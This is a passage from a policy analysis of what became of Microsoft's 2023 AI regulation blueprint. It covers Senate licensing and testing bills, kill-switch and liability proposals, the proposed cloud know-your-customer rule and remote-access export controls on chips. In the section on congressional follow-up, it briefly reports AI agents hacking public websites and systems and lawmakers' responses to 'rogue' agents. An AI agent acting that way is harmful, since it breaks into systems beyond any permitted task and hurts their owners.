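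Licensing would also be difficult for developers of open models, who publish the weights so that anyone can download a model, change it and run it privately. Microsoft wanted license holders to limit deployment according to risk and to monitor models after release. Developers cannot do either once other people have copies. If the regulator insisted on these conditions, licensing would effectively ban the most capable open models, whether or not Congress intended that.

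Microsoft replied that the law would cover very few models. Most AI systems do one narrow task, such as translation, and Smith did not think they needed new legislation. He told Ossoff that models like GPT-4 were relatively easy to regulate because there might be only "1, or 2, or 10" of them. Under the blueprint, developers could also license their own datacenters. Smith acknowledged the danger of a license so demanding that "only a small number of big companies can get it".

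This reply works better for Microsoft's plan than for the senators', which also covered models for high-risk uses. Smith weakened it himself with the hypothetical case of an academic who releases a small open model that does only four things well but could help someone create a dangerous virus. He said such a model would need controls too, although it would be much smaller than a frontier model. Microsoft was trying to build safeguards into its datacenters so that open models could run there safely, but these would not affect copies running elsewhere.

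Research on corporate influence gives the critics only partial support. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and 15 identified agenda-setting as a way the industry exerts influence. Microsoft's promotion of licensing fits that description. But the experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. The study collected expert opinion and did not measure whether companies had changed any particular law. Blumenthal and Hawley had also anticipated the risk of industry influence and wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff.

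### From licenses to compulsory testing

Blumenthal said at the hearing that he hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted news reports that the framework would form the basis of a bill. A year later, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, still reproduced the outline and listed it as proposed but not enacted. The two senators do not appear to have introduced a bill containing the framework's licensing regime.

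Senate leaders were working on a separate plan. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of private forums on AI. The first, which Smith was due to attend, took place the day after Smith testified. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap that did not recommend a licensing regime. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI research and left most regulation to the committees.

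Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on September 29, 2025, with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Developers would have to:

- take part in the program before releasing a model, including an open-source one;
- hand over the model's code, training data and weights if the department asked for them;
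- pay at least $1 million for each day they broke these rules.

The bill requires developers to take part in the program and provide what the department requests, but it doesn't set a safety standard that a model must meet before release. A company could legally release a model even after receiving an alarming report on it. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated the bill's requirements when it reported that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria.

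Licensing appears in the bill only as a possible next step. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements". The plan would also cover continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, which recalls Microsoft's interest in datacenters. The senators had effectively postponed the decisions they could not settle in 2023 until the government had test results. But they went further than Microsoft in proposing to give the government a model's weights.

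The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee rather than the Judiciary Committee, where Blumenthal and Hawley had held their hearings. Republicans had taken control of the Senate in January 2025, and the Commerce Committee's new chair, Ted Cruz, had his own plans for AI legislation. The White House was also warning that regulation could slow innovation and help China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

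A year later, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. AI agents had recently hacked into public websites and systems, and the senators wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the wider alarm by saying that the companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that neither party had united behind a plan and that no bill seemed to have enough support.

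The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also had competition:

- **A power to block releases.** Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would let the government stop the release of an advanced model it judged unsafe. The developer could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drew these terms from a Reuters report, since the senators had published no text. They had not agreed on how much power the government should have.
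- **A kill switch.** Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed that developers build a human-operated off switch into powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This is much closer to Microsoft's idea of a safety brake than anything in the 2023 framework, but it applies to the model itself and not specifically to the infrastructure it controls.
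- **Audits and disclosure.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed independent audits and public safety plans for large developers. Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which cost it support among some Democrats and safety advocates.

The Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar draft comes closest to licensing because it would give the government a veto. But unlike a licensing regime, it would reportedly let a developer go ahead unless the government intervened.

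Hawley meanwhile returned to liability, another part of the 2023 framework. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's support for new regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

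### Do Microsoft and OpenAI still want licenses?

Altman reversed his 2023 position on prior approval. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous", according to the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

Axios (2025) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and the other companies at the hearing pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, likewise wrote that all four witnesses, including Smith, urged a hands-off approach, but named only Altman as an example of the change. The evidence that Microsoft abandoned licensing is therefore weaker than the evidence that OpenAI did.

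In June 2026, the Trump administration showed that it could keep a model off the market without a licensing law. The Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export controls to withdraw two Anthropic models worldwide, and officials later pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of another model. The government had eased both restrictions by early July, according to Stan's *Brad Smith* (2026). Smith thought the administration was right to act on the risk from one of the Anthropic models but wrong to use export controls to do it. In an interview with Nolan (*Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, 2026), he complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules". A licensing law could have supplied such rules, but so could other legislation.

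By October 2026, Smith was again asking for binding rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, reports that he told the BBC a washing machine was subject to more safety rules than AI, and called for global regulation with emergency brakes and incident reports. Mills (2026), in *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*, adds that he wanted independent, government-led evaluation of AI products before release. It is unclear whether Smith thinks a regulator should be able to refuse permission after such an evaluation, as it could have under the licensing regime he supported in 2023.

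## What became of the plan to make cloud companies identify and report customers?

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. The department has apparently never issued a final rule. The government has since tried to control foreign use of American chips mainly through export licenses, which serve a different purpose from the customer checks Microsoft had in mind.

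### Two executive orders

The identity checks go back to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order was about hacking, not AI. Foreign hackers were renting servers from American companies, using them for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain the records. Some rented through foreign resellers, which made them even harder to trace. The White House wanted providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning computing power, storage or networks rented over the internet, to verify customers' identities when they opened accounts and to keep records.

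The Department of Commerce (2021) asked for public comments that September and received 21. Inside Cybersecurity (2021) reported that Microsoft and Google Cloud were among the companies that warned that the plan would damage American cloud services. By the time Microsoft published its blueprint, the government had been working on KYC for cloud companies for more than two years, and Microsoft had already criticized the plan.

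Executive Order 14110 added AI to this unfinished project in October 2023. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to require American IaaS providers to report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have to send the same information to their American supplier, which would pass it on to Commerce. Section 4.2(d) required the resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

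The training reports are the part most likely to reflect Microsoft's influence. The 2021 order contains nothing like them, while the blueprint had suggested that a regulator receive reports of very large uses of compute. But the White House added them to an existing plan for monitoring foreign customers, and officials worried about foreign hackers could have thought of them on their own.

### What the proposed cloud rule required

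On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*.

The rule applied to any American company that rented out computing resources on which customers could run software of their choice. It covered American resellers, free trials and services such as content delivery networks, but not foreign subsidiaries of American providers or companies that only registered domain names. The bureau estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. It reached the upper figure by counting every telecommunications reseller in the country, although most of them probably sold no cloud services.

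Each provider would write a customer identification program and certify every year that it had updated the program. It would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from all customers, including Americans, because it could not otherwise tell who was foreign. It would then verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreign individual who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it.

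Providers could choose their own methods of verification, as long as these let them form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They had to set out in the program what they would do if verification failed, including when they would refuse or close an account. They would keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account.

An American provider could work only with foreign resellers whose identification programs met the same standard. If Commerce asked for a copy of a reseller's program, the provider had ten days to supply it. If the provider received evidence that a reseller was not running its program, the provider had 30 days to end the relationship.

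A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program if it had good security practices for deterring abuse of its services. The commerce secretary would decide after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. An exempt provider would still have to file the training reports.

A cloud provider would have to report a transaction with a foreign person that "could result in the training of a large AI model" with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, in the wording quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). These capabilities included finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets and spreading disinformation. The word "could" matters because a provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but may not know what the customer is computing.

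The duty applied only if the provider had "knowledge" of the transaction. The bureau defined knowledge to include awareness that a transaction was highly probable, which officials could infer if a provider consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A provider therefore could not escape the duty simply by not asking questions about a customer renting a very large cluster. Export regulations use a similar definition of knowledge.

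The bureau planned to publish technical conditions separately and revise them as technology changed, rather than set a compute threshold in the proposal. Until it published them, the default in Executive Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

Violating the proposed rule could bring civil or criminal penalties. Commerce could also forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers from a whole country, if it linked them to a pattern of cyberattacks. This was the proposal's only real power to stop someone from using American computers, and it depended on links to cyberattacks, not on the risks of an AI model.

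### A worked example

Suppose that a French company rents a cluster in Texas with exactly the capacity in the executive order. At full speed, the cluster would reach the compute threshold in:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

At 40% of that speed, the same run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Once the planned run exceeded 10^26 operations, the duties would depend on who rented the cluster and how:

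| Customer | Identity check | Report on the training run |
|---|---|---|
| French company renting directly from an American provider | The provider verifies the company and its foreign owners | The provider reports to Commerce |
| French company renting through a French reseller | The reseller verifies them | The reseller reports to the provider, which reports to Commerce |
| American company with no foreign owners | The provider collects the customer's details but need not verify them | None under this rule |

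The report would contain the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. It would not have to describe the model's abilities or safety test results, and the French company would not need permission to start the run.

The reporting duty did not cover American customers because both executive orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for dealing with threats from abroad. While Executive Order 14110 was in force, an American developer had to report its own training directly to the government and give more detail about the model. The cloud rule was meant to fill a gap, since a foreign developer might never answer a request from the US government but its American cloud provider would.

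Very few foreign customers could have triggered a training report in 2024, because a cluster of 10^20 operations per second takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI processor of the time. The identity checks would have applied much more widely, including to a foreign student trying out a small server for free.

### How Microsoft's version differed

The proposed cloud rule required identity checks on foreign customers regardless of what they used the service for. Under Microsoft's KY3C principle, a cloud operator's duty depended on how the customer used the technology, so it could apply to American customers as easily as to foreign ones.

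Commerce would also have received the French company's name and address but, unlike the regulator Microsoft had proposed, would have had no licenses to check them against. It could therefore have used the report mainly to learn what foreigners were building.

At the Senate hearing in September 2023, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Brad Smith how companies could combat Chinese influence campaigns. Smith recommended updated export controls and KYC rules like those for banks, so that a company offering an AI service would know who was abusing it and be better able to stop them. The proposed rule would have left out many AI services. It covered rented infrastructure on which customers run their own software, so it probably would not have applied to a company that only sold access to a finished model or chatbot, even though a propagandist could use such a service to write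 fake posts without renting infrastructure.

### Did Microsoft oppose its own idea?

The bureau received nearly 500 comments (Friedman, 2024, *BSA’s Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). Microsoft filed its comments on April 29, 2024, the deadline. It asked the bureau to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and to reduce the information that providers had to collect (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

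Although Microsoft had campaigned for KYC, its objection to this KYC rule fits its earlier position. It had never asked for checks on every foreign cloud customer, and it was now requesting "targeted" requirements. Microsoft had also complained about the cloud plan in 2021, so its view of broad identity checks had not changed after it published the blueprint.

The objection that Friedman quotes is about collecting customer data. Microsoft would have contradicted itself more clearly by opposing reports on large training runs, because it had suggested such reports.

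The filing shows the limits of Microsoft's support for regulation. Microsoft had cited banks' KYC rules as a model, and those rules require checks on ordinary customers as well as suspicious ones. When the government proposed something nearly as broad for the cloud, Microsoft argued for a narrower requirement. It had a commercial reason to do so, since each check costs money and may send a foreign customer to a foreign competitor. That motive does not make its criticism wrong, and organizations with no cloud business raised similar problems.

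### The other objections

Many critics doubted that identity checks would stop competent hackers, who can use stolen identities or front companies. BSA, a software trade group that includes Microsoft, had told the Commerce Department in 2021 that attackers skilled enough to launch operations from American servers could also evade the checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called know-your-customer requirements costly and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale, and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order.

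In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology also described drawbacks of customer identification but saw promise in the exemption for abuse-prevention programs. To make the exemption workable, the institute wanted the bureau to specify what a program must include at minimum, give companies time to build one and provide due process before revoking an exemption.

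These arguments are stronger against the identity checks than against the training reports. A hacker can rent a small server under a false name, attack from it, and abandon it the next day. Someone renting 100,000 chips for a month has to negotiate with the provider and pay an enormous bill, so it is much harder to stay anonymous. A front company could still hide the real customer, but the provider would know about the training run.

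The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, warned in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* that the rule would create large collections of personal data. It disputed that better cybersecurity required companies to collect such data and disclose it to the government. The Consumer Choice Center raised similar concerns in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) and added that the rule threatened online speech and commerce. These objections were stronger because the plan was to collect details from Americans as well as foreigners.

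The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) argued that the proposal risked exceeding the powers Congress had granted. It also said the bureau was abandoning the government's cooperative approach to cybersecurity, and criticized the exemption process. The duty to collect data about Americans may have been the most vulnerable part of the rule in court, because its legal basis was an emergency caused by foreign attacks.

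Commerce had already responded to some of these points in the proposal, which took account of the 2021 comments. Commerce dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers as too burdensome, let each provider design its own checks, and allowed small resellers to adopt a supplier's program. It accepted that the rule would impose costs but believed that many providers already collected most of the information. To protect privacy, it required secure storage and limited access to the records. Its answer to the argument that skilled attackers would get around the checks was weaker. Agencies normally reply to comments when they issue a final rule, but Commerce never issued one, so the 2024 critics did not receive a full response.

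### Only one of the two orders survives

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. A March 2026 White House notice on the national emergency over cyberattacks lists both orders and records only the later one as revoked. A tracker of Federal Register documents showed no final rule matching the proposal in early 2026.

The revocation removed the legal basis for the training reports and for the detailed duties on foreign resellers. The identity checks still have a legal basis because Executive Order 13984 requires the commerce secretary to propose them. Commerce could therefore finish a narrower rule without a new order from the president. That rule would target hacking, much as Trump had intended in 2021, and would lack the part that most resembled Microsoft's blueprint.

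### Export controls on rented chips

American limits on chip sales to China did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau narrowed this exception in stages.

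In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration had issued that January. Under guidance the department published at the same time, exporters and cloud companies might need a license if they knew that chips would be used to train an AI model for a weapons program or military intelligence agency in China or another restricted country. The guidance covered only a few uses and did not create a general duty to identify customers.

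In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) brought back KYC as a binding requirement, but only for sales of certain chips to China. According to the Federal Register text, the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized users from accessing them remotely. Exporters must also give the bureau a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

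Some members of Congress wanted to change the law. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in the House in 2025, would extend export controls to remote use of restricted technology. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report foreign training runs whether or not they suspected misuse.

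The bureau took the largest step on November 19, 2026, when an interim rule on remote access took effect. An exporter now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a datacenter will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Datacenters that already serve such companies on this scale have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the terms may change.

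The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, 12 million units equal 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 750 H100 chips. That is less than a hundredth of the cluster capacity threshold in Executive Order 14110. At full speed, a cluster of this size would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations.

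The threshold is low because the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy, and they can do a great deal with 750 chips short of training a record-breaking model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the target as datacenters in third countries, so the French company renting in Texas would probably not be affected. Even a French company renting in France could train a model of any size if it had no parent in a restricted country.

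Datacenter operators will have to know where their customers and their customers' parent companies are based, a form of "know your customer" (KYC) requirement. They may also need a license. Unlike the datacenter license in Microsoft's blueprint, this license depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, and it does not require the operator to find out whether the customer's model is dangerous.
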